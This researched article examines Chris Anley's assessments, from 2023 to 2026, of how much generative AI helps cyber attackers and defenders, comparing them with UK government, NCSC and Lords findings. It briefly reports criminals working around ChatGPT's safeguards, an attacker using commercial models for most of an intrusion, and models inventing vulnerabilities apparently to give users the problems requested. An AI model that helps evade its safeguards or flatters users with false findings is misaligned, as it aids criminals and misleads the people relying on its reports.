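# Chris Anley on how much generative AI helps cyber attackers and defenders

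## Chris Anley and his 2023 test of ChatGPT on vulnerable code

Chris Anley is Chief Scientist at NCC Group, a British company that tests computer security and helps organisations respond to cyber attacks. Since early 2023 he has commented publicly on how much generative AI (software that produces text, code, images or sound on request) helps attackers and defenders. In 2023 he saw small to moderate gains for attackers from large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. That September he gave evidence on the models' risks to a House of Lords committee, according to NCC Group's *Security of large language models (LLMs)* (2023). By February 2026 he had named several advantages for defenders in NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a press statement on the report of that name, and added that "time will tell" whether they tip the balance.

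Uplift is the usual word for what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it, in speed, scale or skill. It can be an efficiency gain, which makes a familiar task faster, or a capability gain, which makes a new task possible. Writing more emails per hour is an efficiency gain for a fraudster and worsens an existing problem, while gaining the ability to break into a bank's servers is a capability gain and creates a new threat. Two British public bodies study how much uplift AI gives attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the government's technical authority on cyber security. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

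Anley has carried out thousands of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), code audits and design reviews since 1996, according to *Chris Anley*, his official NCC Group biography. He was a founder and director of NGSSoftware, a London security firm. O'Reilly's *About the Authors* credits him with discovering vulnerabilities (flaws that weaken a program's security) in Microsoft Windows, Oracle, MySQL and other widely used products. Code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability is called an exploit. He co-wrote *The Shellcoder's Handbook*, which O'Reilly describes as a best-selling book on vulnerability research, and *The Database Hacker's Handbook*, on breaking into and defending seven popular database servers.

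Anley's employer gives him useful evidence but also has a commercial interest in his findings. NCC Group's cyber security work brought in £227.4 million in the year to September 2025, according to its *Preliminary audited results for the year ended 30 September 2025* (2025). In January 2026 NCC Group (2026) announced the sale of Escode, its other business, leaving only security. Because clients call the company in after real attacks, Anley has access to incident data that few academic researchers have. Incident data is the knowledge that security firms and agencies gain from the cases they handle. But the company also earns more when clients worry about AI, and its *AI cyber security and the reality behind the headlines* describes securing AI systems as a growing line of work. NCC Group also sells human code review, so a finding that a chatbot reviews code badly suits its commercial interests.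 Anley's experiment is fairly well protected against suspicion of bias because he published his prompts, the code and the answers for anyone to check.

### Three versions of one flaw

Anley (2023) reported the experiment in *Security Code Review With ChatGPT* on 9 February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release. He took the code from Damn Vulnerable Web Application, a deliberately insecure teaching program written in the web language PHP. It contains the same type of flaw at several levels of protection. Anley used the low, medium and "impossible" levels, but not the "high" one.

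He chose a command injection flaw. A web page asks the user for a network address, and the server runs the system command `ping` on that address and displays the result. In the low version, the program adds whatever the user typed to the end of the command. Someone who types a semicolon and a second command after the address can get the server to run both, and will probably be able to take control of the machine.

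Anley asked ChatGPT to describe the security vulnerabilities in this code, and it listed three. One was command injection, for which it correctly identified the source (the user's input) and the destination (the PHP function `shell_exec`, which runs system commands). Another, "remote code execution", was the same flaw under a different name. The code does call `shell_exec` in two places, once for Windows and once for other systems, but the answer did not mention this. The remaining item was cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes a user's browser send a request the user did not intend. Anley marked this as a false positive, a reported flaw that does not exist, because another file loads this one and might contain the protection. He compared ChatGPT's performance to a talking dog, which is remarkable because it can talk at all.

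ChatGPT did better on the medium version, which deletes two dangerous character sequences (`&&` and `;`) from the input before using it. An attacker can get round that with other characters. ChatGPT identified the weakness of such a blacklist, the command injection that remains, the program's acceptance of input by more than one route, and the unfiltered display of the command's output. Anley judged the review useful, though he thought "easily" was too strong a word for how an attacker would bypass the filter, and he noted that ChatGPT this time treated the two calls to `shell_exec` as one vulnerability. He was a little generous in accepting the point about unfiltered output. He acknowledged that it depends on the same missing file that had led him to reject the forgery item, but he let it stand because the line looks wrong to an experienced reviewer.

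In the "impossible" version, the program splits the input at the dots and checks that there are exactly four parts and that each is a number before it rebuilds the address and runs the command. It also checks a token that guards against request forgery. ChatGPT listed four vulnerabilities, all of them false positives. One was command injection, which it blamed on a lack of input validation, although the code does validate the input. Anley noted one real oddity that ChatGPT missed. PHP's number check allows spaces and decimals, so a user can enter slightly malformed numbers, but nothing that is not a number. The answer was as fluent and confident as the good one on the medium version, and a reviewer would have had to spend time disproving each item.

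### One added line

Anley then cut the program down to a few lines, to rule out the missing file and the length of the code as explanations for ChatGPT's mistakes. The short version copied the variable `$target` into `$t1`, then ran `ping` on `$t1`. ChatGPT reported command injection, which is right if an attacker controls `$target`. Anley then inserted one line, `$t1 = 'x';`, between the copying and the command. This made the code safe, because `$t1` now held the letter x whatever the user typed. ChatGPT again reported that an attacker could inject commands through `$target`, and gave an example that would delete every file on the server.

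This is the most informative part of the post because the two programs differ only in the detail that determines the correct answer. A reviewer who traces the data from its source to its destination will answer differently for each program, while one who relies on the code's general appearance will give the same answer for both.

The results improved when Anley asked for a comparison. Shown the low and medium versions together, ChatGPT explained that the second removes certain characters and that this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, which Anley called absolutely correct. Shown the low and "impossible" versions together, it described the token check and the validation of the four numbers, again broadly correctly. When asked for vulnerabilities in the same "impossible" code, it had denied that any validation existed. The wording of that request may have contributed to the error,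 since asking for "the" vulnerabilities presupposes that there are some. But wording cannot fully explain the false reports, because Anley asked for "any" vulnerabilities in the minimal case and still got a false one.

He also asked ChatGPT to fix the low version. The new code checked that the input was a valid address and escaped it before passing it to the system, which fixed the command injection. But it did not properly fix the display problem, and it used a filter that PHP's developers had deprecated. It also contained a `return` statement that might exit the program at the wrong point, depending on code that neither ChatGPT nor Anley had. Anley found it striking that ChatGPT could edit the program at all, but he would not have used the result without careful revision by someone who understood it.

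### What the experiment can bear

Anley argues that ChatGPT was producing "the sort of continuation" that tends to follow a given input, rather than reviewing anything. OpenAI had trained it on an enormous body of text, including many discussions of security flaws. It would write a lemon meringue pie recipe just as well, for the same reason. As a joke, he also asked it three times how many words were in the sentence "How many words are in this sentence?" It answered six, eight and six, but the correct answer is seven.

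The explanation fits the minimal case very well, because code that joins a variable to a shell command resembles many published examples of command injection, and one extra line barely changes that resemblance. It is less useful as a forecast. Any success can be attributed to something in the training data, as Anley does with the repaired code, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against the explanation. Knowing how a model produces text is also not enough to predict how good a later model's text will be.

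He had other objections to using ChatGPT for this work:

- ChatGPT could handle about 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and output together, which a real program exceeds almost at once.
- The test was the easiest kind available. The dangerous functions have famous names, and ordinary rule-based scanning tools find such flaws immediately. Many serious flaws, such as a way round a login, depend on ideas peculiar to one program and spread over many files.
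- A reviewer cannot trust output that is convincing whether or not it is true.
- Using the service means handing source code, often confidential or under licence, to another company.

Anley himself called it a quick experiment that readers should not take too seriously. It covered one type of flaw in one language, with a handful of prompts and no systematic repeats, so it gives no error rate. The successes are hard to interpret because the code was public and well known, and the program and commentary on it may have been in ChatGPT's training data. The failures are easier to interpret. If a tool reports nonexistent flaws in a few lines of the simplest case, nobody should rely on it for harder ones, and one clear example is enough to show that. *Safety, Security, Privacy & Prompts*, an NCC Group whitepaper from later in 2023, was about right in concluding that the results were mixed, the method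 was not reliable, and expert oversight remained crucial.

### Later tests of the same kind

Anley's results may partly reflect the state of ChatGPT in early 2023. Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, ran a larger test of the same sort twice, about a year apart. They took 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT, ran conventional scanners over them and checked the results by hand. In October 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 18 of 32 confirmed vulnerabilities. In September 2025, on an enlarged set of 56, GPT-4.1 found 46, GPT-5 found 44 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 found 45. They repaired 42, 44 and 43 respectively. The added code does not explain the rise, because the 2025 models found between 21 and 23 of the 28 vulnerabilities in the older part of the collection.

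The 2025 models still produced false positives. All three reported several weaknesses in a file containing only one harmless line that prints a fixed message. The researchers suspected that models tend to give users the problems they ask for, and their own prompt included the words "You must find security issues". They also warn that the sample is small and that the newer models may have been exposed to their published data. A scanner had first flagged every confirmed flaw, so the detection rates cover only flaws that older tools could already find.

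Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) ran a close equivalent of Anley's minimal case on a large scale in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They gave models 1,000 pairs of functions, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. GPT-5.2 flagged both in 82% of pairs and got 11% right; Claude Opus 4.8 flagged both in 53% and got 18% right. A model that flagged each function with a fixed probability *p*, regardless of the code, would get *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right, at most 25%, and the same share backwards. Both of these models got only about 2% backwards, far fewer than they got right, so the repair does sometimes change their answer, though in most pairs it does not.

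Cichoń and Dmitruk also ran a test that bears on Anley's explanation. For six smaller open models, they trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers that a model computes while processing the code. The classifier ranked the vulnerable function above its repaired version about four times in five, while the models' written answers were at or not far above chance. The internal numbers therefore contained at least some of the information that separates safe from unsafe code, but the models made little use of it in their answers.

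Isolated functions are a harsh test, since whether code is safe often depends on the code around it. Models in 2026 can work as agents, opening files and searching a whole program, which largely answers the 4,096-token objection. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) came closest to Anley's test in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*. They gave six models four real PHP plugins for the WordPress publishing system, two of them over 300,000 lines long, each with one known vulnerability. Over five prompts and three rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw 63% of the time and the weakest model 35%. No model found the flaw in the Responsive Lightbox plugin, and none gave fully consistent results when the researchers repeated the same request.

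Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight models on larger and more heavily examined software, using 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as the Firefox browser. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, counting only reports that explained the actual cause. In about two thirds of the misses, the agent had flagged a correct file for a wrong reason. When agents reviewed repaired versions, the grader never judged that a report had identified the removed flaw as still present. Yang and colleagues call this a narrow check that does not measure false positives, so it does not settle the problem raised by Anley's minimal case. Over nine in ten of the reports with any findings still named a file that had held the flaw. Anley's objection about abstraction is now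 much weaker, but his objection about trust has weakened less, partly because researchers still count the flaws a model finds more carefully than the ones it makes up.

### Phishing, cloned voices and malware

Reviewing code is mainly defenders' work. Anley's early view of what attackers gain comes from an NCC Group article that reports a conversation with him and advises readers to "proceed with caution". Most of the article paraphrases him, so it is weak evidence of his exact wording. It is undated but was probably published in spring 2023, because it describes the February experiment as recent, and its reading list omits the 25 April 2023 instalment of NCC Group's machine learning series but includes the previous one.

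The article covers three uses. Language models suit social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access, money or information, because they write plausible text in endless variations and without the spelling mistakes that give many phishing emails away. Voice cloning can also be used for social engineering. The article mentions reports of fraudsters posing as executives to redirect payments, and concludes that companies must change how they approve payments because a familiar voice on the telephone no longer proves who is speaking. It also claims that people with little or no coding ability can use language models to adapt malware that others wrote.

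The article describes the change as one of "ease, quantity, and speed", which is an efficiency gain, since hackers could already write phishing emails and malware. It also describes a lower "barrier to entry" for writing malware, which is a modest capability gain for people who couldn't write it before. But it adds that some coding and security skills are still necessary, and it gives no example of a novice who had succeeded this way. The whitepaper later that year gave somewhat more evidence. NCC Group's threat intelligence team had seen criminals working together on ways around ChatGPT's safeguards, as well as advertisements for WormGPT, a language model without any. This shows that criminals were interested, but not how much they gained.

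Anley's experiment suggests one reason to expect uneven gains. ChatGPT was convincing even when it was wrong, which is enough for a phishing email, but an exploit has to work. An attacker who asked ChatGPT to find a program's weaknesses in early 2023 would have received the same mixture of real and imaginary flaws that Anley did, and would have needed the skill to tell them apart or the patience to try each one.

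## His evidence to the House of Lords and the official assessments of 2023 and 2024

On 19 September 2023 Anley gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, on a panel about the risks of large language models. The other witnesses were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Phil Blunsom of the model developer Cohere, and Lyric Jain of Logically, a company that tracks disinformation. Baroness Harding asked for the most immediate risks, already emerging or possible within one to three years. Anley put the increase in cyber risk from AI "today in verifiable things we are seeing" at "small to moderate" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

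### Three kinds of evidence

Anley began with the many attacks that NCC Group's clients had called it in to handle, in which the company saw "little to no direct evidence" of AI. But investigators who arrive after an attack can miss the use of AI, because a well-written phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The lack of evidence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt conspicuous uses, such as malware that queries a language model while it runs, than to doubt AI-written phishing.

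The next kind was threat intelligence, which the company gathers by watching new methods and trends in attacks on other organisations. Anley reported "anecdotal evidence" of fake emails that persuade people to open a link or document, fake websites that collect passwords, and cloned voices. These are all forms of social engineering. Anecdotes show that criminals have tried these methods, but not how often they try or succeed. Blunsom agreed about voice cloning, telling the peers that software could already copy a person's voice perfectly and that few people knew it.

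The last was NCC Group's own research on how attackers might use language models. It had found that the models made attackers slightly more efficient, for example at writing malicious programs, and slightly more capable, so that an attacker might be able to do "some small thing" for the first time. Anley did not tell the committee what the research involved. His published ChatGPT experiment can have been at most part of it, because that experiment tested code review, not attacks.

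He did not explain how he combined these into "small to moderate", and none of them alone supports an estimate above small. The upper end of the range probably allows for fraud, where AI use had appeared in the threat intelligence and where incident investigators are most likely to miss it. The estimate was an expert's judgement, made without measurement and limited to what he could verify.

### A small gain on a high base

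Anley described "hugely increased" risks from ransomware (malicious software that locks or steals data until the victim pays) and, to a lesser extent, from supply chain attacks, which reach many organisations through a shared supplier. Given these risks, he said, even a moderate gain for attackers was "noteworthy and worth monitoring".

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that AI increases the number of successful attacks by 5%. That means 10 more attacks a year in a country that has 200, and 500 more in a country that has 10,000. Suppose also that the average loss is £50,000 in the first country and £200,000 in the second, because ransomware gangs there have become good at extortion. The extra loss is then £500,000 a year in the first country and £100 million in the second, which is 200 times as much.

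This arithmetic depends on AI multiplying attacks that would have happened anyway. That is a reasonable assumption for an efficiency gain, but less so for a capability gain that brings in new attackers, because their attacks add to the total regardless of its previous size. Anley's argument therefore works best for efficiency gains, which he and NCC Group had stressed most in 2023.

An increase due to AI is also harder to notice when there are already many attacks. Five hundred extra attacks are easy to miss in a total of 10,000, because that total may rise or fall by more than 500 from one year to the next for other reasons. A firm could handle some of those 500 cases and still report little to no direct evidence of AI.

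### How NCC Group dropped "small"

Two days after the hearing, NCC Group accurately summarised Anley's estimate as "small to moderate". On 2 February 2024, NCC Group (2024) wrote instead that he had told the committee of "moderate" but "noteworthy" gains in attackers' efficiency and capability.

At the hearing, Anley called both the efficiency gain and the capability gain small. He described the overall increase in risk as "small to moderate", and used "moderate" by itself only when he said that even a moderate gain would be worth monitoring. NCC Group's later version drops "small" and applies "moderate" to the gains themselves, which makes his estimate sound higher than it was. This may just be careless shortening, though it also suits the company's commercial interest. The transcript is the better source for what Anley thought in 2023, particularly as the September release also quotes some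 of his policy remarks in words that differ slightly from the official record.

### The government's forecast to 2025

The UK government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* in October 2023, about five weeks after the hearing. The paper drew on intelligence assessments as well as research and expert opinion. The government agreed with Anley on the main point, judging that over the next 18 months generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. It expected faster, larger and more effective attacks through tailored phishing and copied malware, but considered it less likely that criminals would succeed in using AI to create novel malware. It described experiments in finding vulnerabilities and evading detection as "significantly less mature".

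It expressed more concern than Anley about the least skilled attackers. AI would "almost certainly" let them carry out "previously unattainable attacks", whereas Anley had spoken of "some small thing". The two views may be closer than they sound, because a convincing phishing campaign is a small thing to an experienced security tester but was previously unattainable for a fraudster who cannot write good English. Anley spoke of "an attacker" without saying how skilled.

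The government also attached percentages to its words. "Almost certain" meant 95–100%, "highly likely" 80–90%, "realistic possibility" 40–50% and "unlikely" 25–35%. It thought generative AI "unlikely" to fully automate computer hacking by 2025, which on this scale meant about a one in three chance. Nothing Anley told the committee suggests that he thought full automation was that close, but nobody asked him for a probability and he didn't give one.

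### The NCSC's forecast by attacker and task

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, is the most useful official text for comparison because it separates attackers by skill and attacks by stage. The NCSC looked two years ahead and used the same terms for probability. Its ratings cover reconnaissance (researching a target), social engineering, tools, lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network) and exfiltration (copying data out).

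| Attacker | Reconnaissance | Social engineering | Malware and exploits | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base | Moderate uplift, from a low base | No uplift | Uplift |

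The scale rises from minimal to moderate, then to plain "uplift" and significant, so "moderate uplift" is the second lowest level. The NCSC rated most of the technical work at or below that level, which fits Anley's estimate well. It gave higher ratings for all attackers in social engineering, where his threat intelligence had found AI in use. The "low base" in the table refers to the attackers' own lack of skill, so a novice who gains significant uplift may still be well behind a professional.

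The NCSC also explained why it expected AI to help so little with malware. AI would make existing techniques more efficient, but the work would still depend on human expertise. AI might produce malware that could get past security filters, but only if it was trained on good exploit data, and the NCSC saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states held enough of it. This reasoning depends on the assumption that general-purpose models would not become good at the work without an attacker's own data. The NCSC acknowledged something similar when it said that it assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning systems that would change society, and warned that one could have large effects on malware and on exploits for flaws that nobody has yet fixed.

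Anley had treated ransomware as the reason a modest gain from AI mattered, but the NCSC thought AI was likely to increase ransomware itself, because better phishing gives criminals more ways into a network. It also expected attackers to use AI to sort through large amounts of data faster and find what was worth stealing, which Anley had not mentioned. The time between the release of a security update and the first attacks on those who had not installed it was already shrinking, and the NCSC judged that AI would shorten it further.

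Anley and the NCSC appear to disagree on one point about the present. The NCSC stated that every type of attacker was "already using AI, to varying degrees", four months after Anley had reported little to no direct evidence of this in real incidents. They can both be right, because an intelligence agency can watch attackers at work, while an incident response firm mostly sees the traces they leave. If this explains the difference, the NCSC's statement is a reason to read Anley's incident evidence as showing that AI rarely leaves traces, and to be more cautious about concluding that attackers rarely used it.

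The NCSC's most quoted judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over two years. "Almost certainly" describes how sure the NCSC was that attacks would increase, and the increase could still be small. Anley's "small to moderate" was a rough estimate of the effect's present size, with no probability attached. He was not making a forecast, so the two statements do not conflict.

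The NCSC said that more cyber operations, of greater complexity and impact, would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. This is a poor test of its forecast because ransomware had already increased hugely by Anley's account, with little visible help from AI, and a further rise could have the same causes.

Both official assessments also covered what AI does for defenders, which Anley's testimony did not. The government expected AI to improve digital defences. The NCSC expected better detection and more secure design to offset some of the threat, and said more work was needed to understand how much. Anley publicly addressed that question in February 2026, after the NCSC had extended its forecast to 2027.

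### The Lords committee's report

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (HL Paper 54) on 2 February 2024. Looking three years ahead, the committee concluded that the most immediate security concerns came from making existing malicious activities easier, "rather than qualitatively new risks". This matches Anley's view almost exactly but adds little support for it, because the committee cited his own testimony among its sources for the finding, along with the government's October paper. The NCSC's agreement is stronger support, because the NCSC drew on classified intelligence as well as industry knowledge.

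The committee reported Anley as saying that language models provided efficiency and "lower barriers to entry", but no "game-changing capability leaps". Neither phrase is in the transcript. The second is a fair paraphrase of "a small gain in capability". The first narrows his remark to newcomers, although the NCC Group article from earlier in 2023 used nearly the same words about malware.

The committee put the likely impact of near-term security risks between "minor" and "moderate" on the scale of the government's National Risk Register, where "moderate" means 41 to 200 deaths or hundreds of millions of pounds in damage. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017, the committee's example of a costly attack on unprepared systems, affected 30% of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, which would put it one step below "moderate" on cost. Anley, the NCSC and the committee all used "moderate" within five months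 of each other, but Anley meant an informal estimate of risk, the NCSC meant the second-lowest grade of help to an attacker, and the committee meant a band of deaths and losses, so the shared word isn't evidence that their estimates agreed.

The committee dealt separately with more serious cyber attacks. It considered future models that might carry out advanced attacks semi-autonomously across the internet and improve themselves in the process. It noted research suggesting that such capabilities did not yet exist, and judged catastrophes on that scale unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. Anley had not discussed such attacks when asked about immediate risks.

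In a press release on the day the report was published, NCC Group quoted Anley as calling it "extremely well-considered" and strongly supporting its recommendations. In the headline, NCC Group announced that the committee had adopted the company's recommendations. The two sets of recommendations did overlap, but the committee had heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence, and several others had asked for much the same things.

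### Regulating a product or an offensive capability

NCC Group (2023) sent the committee a written submission before the hearing and published a summary on 8 September. It named bias, the use of models in cyber attacks and attacks on models as risks that governments should consider. Its seven requests included stronger powers and resources for regulators, a timetable for technical standards, periodic reviews of the rules, and checks on language models throughout their working life, with compulsory third-party validation where the risk was high enough. The committee later recommended stronger powers for regulators, common auditing methods and compulsory safety tests for high-risk models. It also cited the submission and a minister's letter when it argued that attackers could move first while public bodies and companies would need time to improve their defences.

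At the hearing, Anley also discussed the security of the models themselves. A model trained on sensitive data can leak it, and an attacker can trick a model into giving a wrong answer. Wrong answers matter most when the model is making a security decision, such as whether a face belongs to a particular person or whether someone may carry out an action. He wanted third-party validation of such systems, openness from developers about how they work, and some form of benchmark for their security. These measures would protect the users of AI systems, but they would do much less to stop a criminal from using a secure chatbot to write phishing emails.

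Anley's first priority for the government was to carry out its March 2023 White Paper, which left AI regulation to existing regulators, with a central team to coordinate them. He thought this made use of each regulator's knowledge of its own sector. He accepted that there was a skills gap, but told the peers that regulators and security bodies were "already very much across this issue".

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee supported the White Paper's approach but was less confident in the regulators. It wrote to ten of them and found that their powers, resources and expertise varied widely. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission had no data scientists or AI governance specialists. Regulators who gave evidence in November 2023 did not seem to know what had happened to the central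 team, which the government said had 23 staff. Anley's description was fair for the NCSC and the better-funded regulators but too generous for the rest.

Anley said that if all this proved insufficient for longer-term risks, governments would need to discuss, arguably at international level, when to stop treating AI as a product and start treating it as "an offensive capability". A regulator checks that a product is safe to sell and use, whereas export controls and arms treaties let governments decide who may have a technology at all. He pointed out that such arrangements already existed for more dangerous technologies, but he raised the change as a question for later and did not recommend it.

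He did not say where the threshold should lie, and it is hard to set one for cyber security because a model that finds vulnerabilities is useful to both attackers and defenders. NCC Group's own testers are paid to break into systems. Controls strict enough to keep such a model from criminals could also keep it from many of the people who repair software. Russell gave the committee more definite limits. He would disqualify any system that broke into another computer or copied itself during testing, and recall it if it did so after release. That rule is easier to apply, but it covers only what a system does itself, and a model could give a human attacker a great deal of help without breaking into anything.

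Either sort of threshold requires agreed measurements, and none existed in early 2024. The government's Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean, confirmed to the committee that there were no agreed warning signs for catastrophic risks from AI. The peers asked AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, to publish an assessment of such signs as an immediate priority.

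## His February 2026 case that defenders have advantages

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* came out on 7 May 2025 and updated the forecast of January 2024. The NCSC still expected AI to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones, but it had changed its mind about which methods mattered most. In 2024 it had given its highest ratings to social engineering and mostly low ones to malware and exploits. Now it thought the most significant development would be AI that helps people find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. It attached the official terms for probability to each judgement:

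| Term | What the NCSC expected by 2027 |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | More frequent and intense attacks; more attacks on known flaws that owners have not fixed; a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that do not |
| Highly likely | Skilled attackers who can adapt or build models get better at finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws with no fix yet); more states and criminals gain AI tools |
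| Realistic possibility | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Unlikely | Somebody fully automates an advanced attack from start to finish |
| Remote chance | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence |

"Unlikely" again left about a one in three chance of full automation, as in the government's forecast of 2023.

The digital divide comes from the race to fix newly disclosed flaws, which attackers were already exploiting within days. AI would help attackers, but it would help only those system owners who had it. The NCSC's press release, in Security On Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from ‘digital divide’*, describes a divide between organisations, while the assessment describes one between systems. The assessment is more accurate, since a well-run hospital can have a modern email service and a scanner that nobody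 has updated for ten years.

### Ciaran Martin on the balance

Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC and led it until 2020, argued a month later in Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025) that three things had kept harm in cyberspace from becoming catastrophic. Systems that lives depend on tend to have fail-safes. The most dangerous capabilities have stayed with the most capable actors, who have some sense of the risks of escalation. And anyone who can use advanced code for harm can normally also use it for good that offsets the harm. Martin did not think AI threatened the fail-safes, but he feared it would spread dangerous capabilities to less restrained actors, and he questioned whether the good uses would still offset the bad.

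The new actors worried him most. He said AI offered no "magic new tools" but would "massively lower the cost" of doing something disruptive, which is a stronger claim than Anley's "small to moderate". He was more hopeful about the search for vulnerabilities, which attackers want to exploit and defenders want to patch. He said "by and large, that has to come out in our favour", but did not explain why. Asked who had the advantage overall, he said it was too early to tell, and he thought much would depend on whether companies had good enough reasons to spend money on security.

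### What Anley wrote about 2025

In January 2025, Anley was still writing mainly about deception. In *AI*, a page of predictions, Anley (2025) warned of fraudsters who clone the voices of a victim's relatives, more convincing phishing, and fake video that people and automated detectors would find almost impossible to spot. He also expected investment in AI to drop off, partly because language models produce falsehoods and this might be a fundamental feature of their design. Investment had not dropped off a year later, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 independent experts, described hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. The failed prediction is somewhat relevant to his later case for defenders, which also relies on a view of what language models cannot do.

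Anley looked back on 2025 in a signed section of NCC Group's *Annual Cyber Security Research Report 2025*, which research director Davis (2026) released on 26 February 2026. He wrote that AI had two capabilities of interest for security, "Automation and Imitation". He considered imitation nearly perfect already, and cloned voices had proved "extremely effective" when NCC Group simulated attacks on its customers. Those simulations show that the method works, but they don't measure how often criminals use it. Automation was at an earlier stage, though in late 2025 he had seen AI agents automate vulnerability research and scanning, along with "some limited initial reports" of attackers using commercial AI systems. He expected significant growth in the coming year.

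### The statement of 3 February 2026

On 3 February 2026, NCC Group published Anley's comments on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report had found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI, but could not determine whether it had made attacks more numerous or more severe. It also said that one AI system in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by the American defence research agency DARPA, found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. According to DARPA's totals, given in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the competing systems together found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43.

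AI was much less reliable at carrying out a whole attack. In research settings it issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what it had done and failed to recover from simple errors. In November 2025 an AI developer had reported that an attacker used its models for 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in for the critical decisions. Nobody had reported an attack in which AI did everything.

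Anley's own observations were similar. NCC Group was seeing generative AI in social engineering but "little evidence of the use of AI to coordinate and carry out attacks", which he expected "at some point". The November case does not contradict this finding, because the developer could read the attacker's requests to its models and an incident investigator cannot. The evidence on social engineering was firmer than in 2023, when he had only anecdotes. His estimate of the gain had hardly changed, and he wrote that AI can "slightly accelerate and slightly improve everything".

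### Faster and more competent attackers

Anley said that AI-run attacks, when they came, would probably show up in incident data as "an increase in attacker speed and competence". He added that this might be hard to detect at first, but did not explain why.

The early cases would be few. Suppose a firm investigates 400 attacks a year, and attackers normally take ten days to go from first entry to data theft. If AI halves that time in 20 cases, the average falls from 10 days to 9.75, a change of six hours that ordinary variation would hide. A gain in competence is even harder to see, because a novice whom AI has raised to the level of an average attacker looks like any other average attacker.

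Attackers may also become faster for other reasons, such as better conventional tools or criminals who specialise in one stage of an attack and sell the result. Some common measures depend on defenders as well as attackers. The time between a break-in and its discovery, for instance, gets shorter when defenders improve, even if attackers work at the same pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that incident reports rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

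Anley's signal is still better than the NCSC's 2024 suggestion to watch for more attacks with greater complexity and impact, because investigators can time an attacker's steps from the records on a victim's machines. It may be most useful if it never appears, because if criminals used AI widely for years and got no faster or more competent, that would be good evidence against a large uplift, unless defences had improved enough to hold them back.

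### The second quotation

Below Anley's statement, the same page has another quotation with no named speaker. It describes AI as letting criminals and states work "at a volume and pace that would be impossible using human teams alone", and calls AI-enabled attacks "the new normal". TechInformed attributes this quotation to Anley, citing a statement NCC Group shared with it.

That is reasonable evidence that the company issued the words under his name. But TechInformed quotes nothing from the passage that is certainly his, and it may have relied on the same press material, in which he is the only named speaker. The two passages also conflict, though less so if "AI-enabled attacks" includes phishing, where Anley agreed that attackers were using AI. It is much harder to reconcile "slightly accelerate and slightly improve everything" with the other passage's claim that the barriers to sophisticated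 attacks "are falling fast".

The unattributed passage ends with a call for organisations to build AI into their security strategies, a service NCC Group sells. The passage attributed to Anley describes what the company's investigators see and is consistent with what he wrote before and after it. It is the safer guide to his views, and it contains his whole case that defenders have advantages.

### Access to the best models

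Anley listed three advantages for defenders, all concerning technical attacks. He offered nothing comparable against social engineering. His case runs against a common view. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, begins with the observation that attackers have historically had significant structural advantages in cyberspace.

He first argued that defenders broadly have "better AI", because they can openly use the most capable frontier models while attackers have to hide. A company that sells access to a model can see what its customers ask for, close their accounts and help the police. An attacker who wants to avoid that has to settle for a model that runs on private machines.

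This works only if the companies notice misuse. They do block accounts that they link to known attackers, and malware that queries a commercial model while it runs stops working properly once the provider suspends the account. The need to hide evidently hinders attackers but doesn't keep them out. The intruder in the November 2025 case did most of the work with a developer's own models, and several state-backed groups have also used commercial models.

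The models that attackers can run privately must also be clearly worse at the tasks that matter, because a better model is of little use to an attacker if a free one can already break into the target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, let attackers work entirely offline, where no provider can monitor them.

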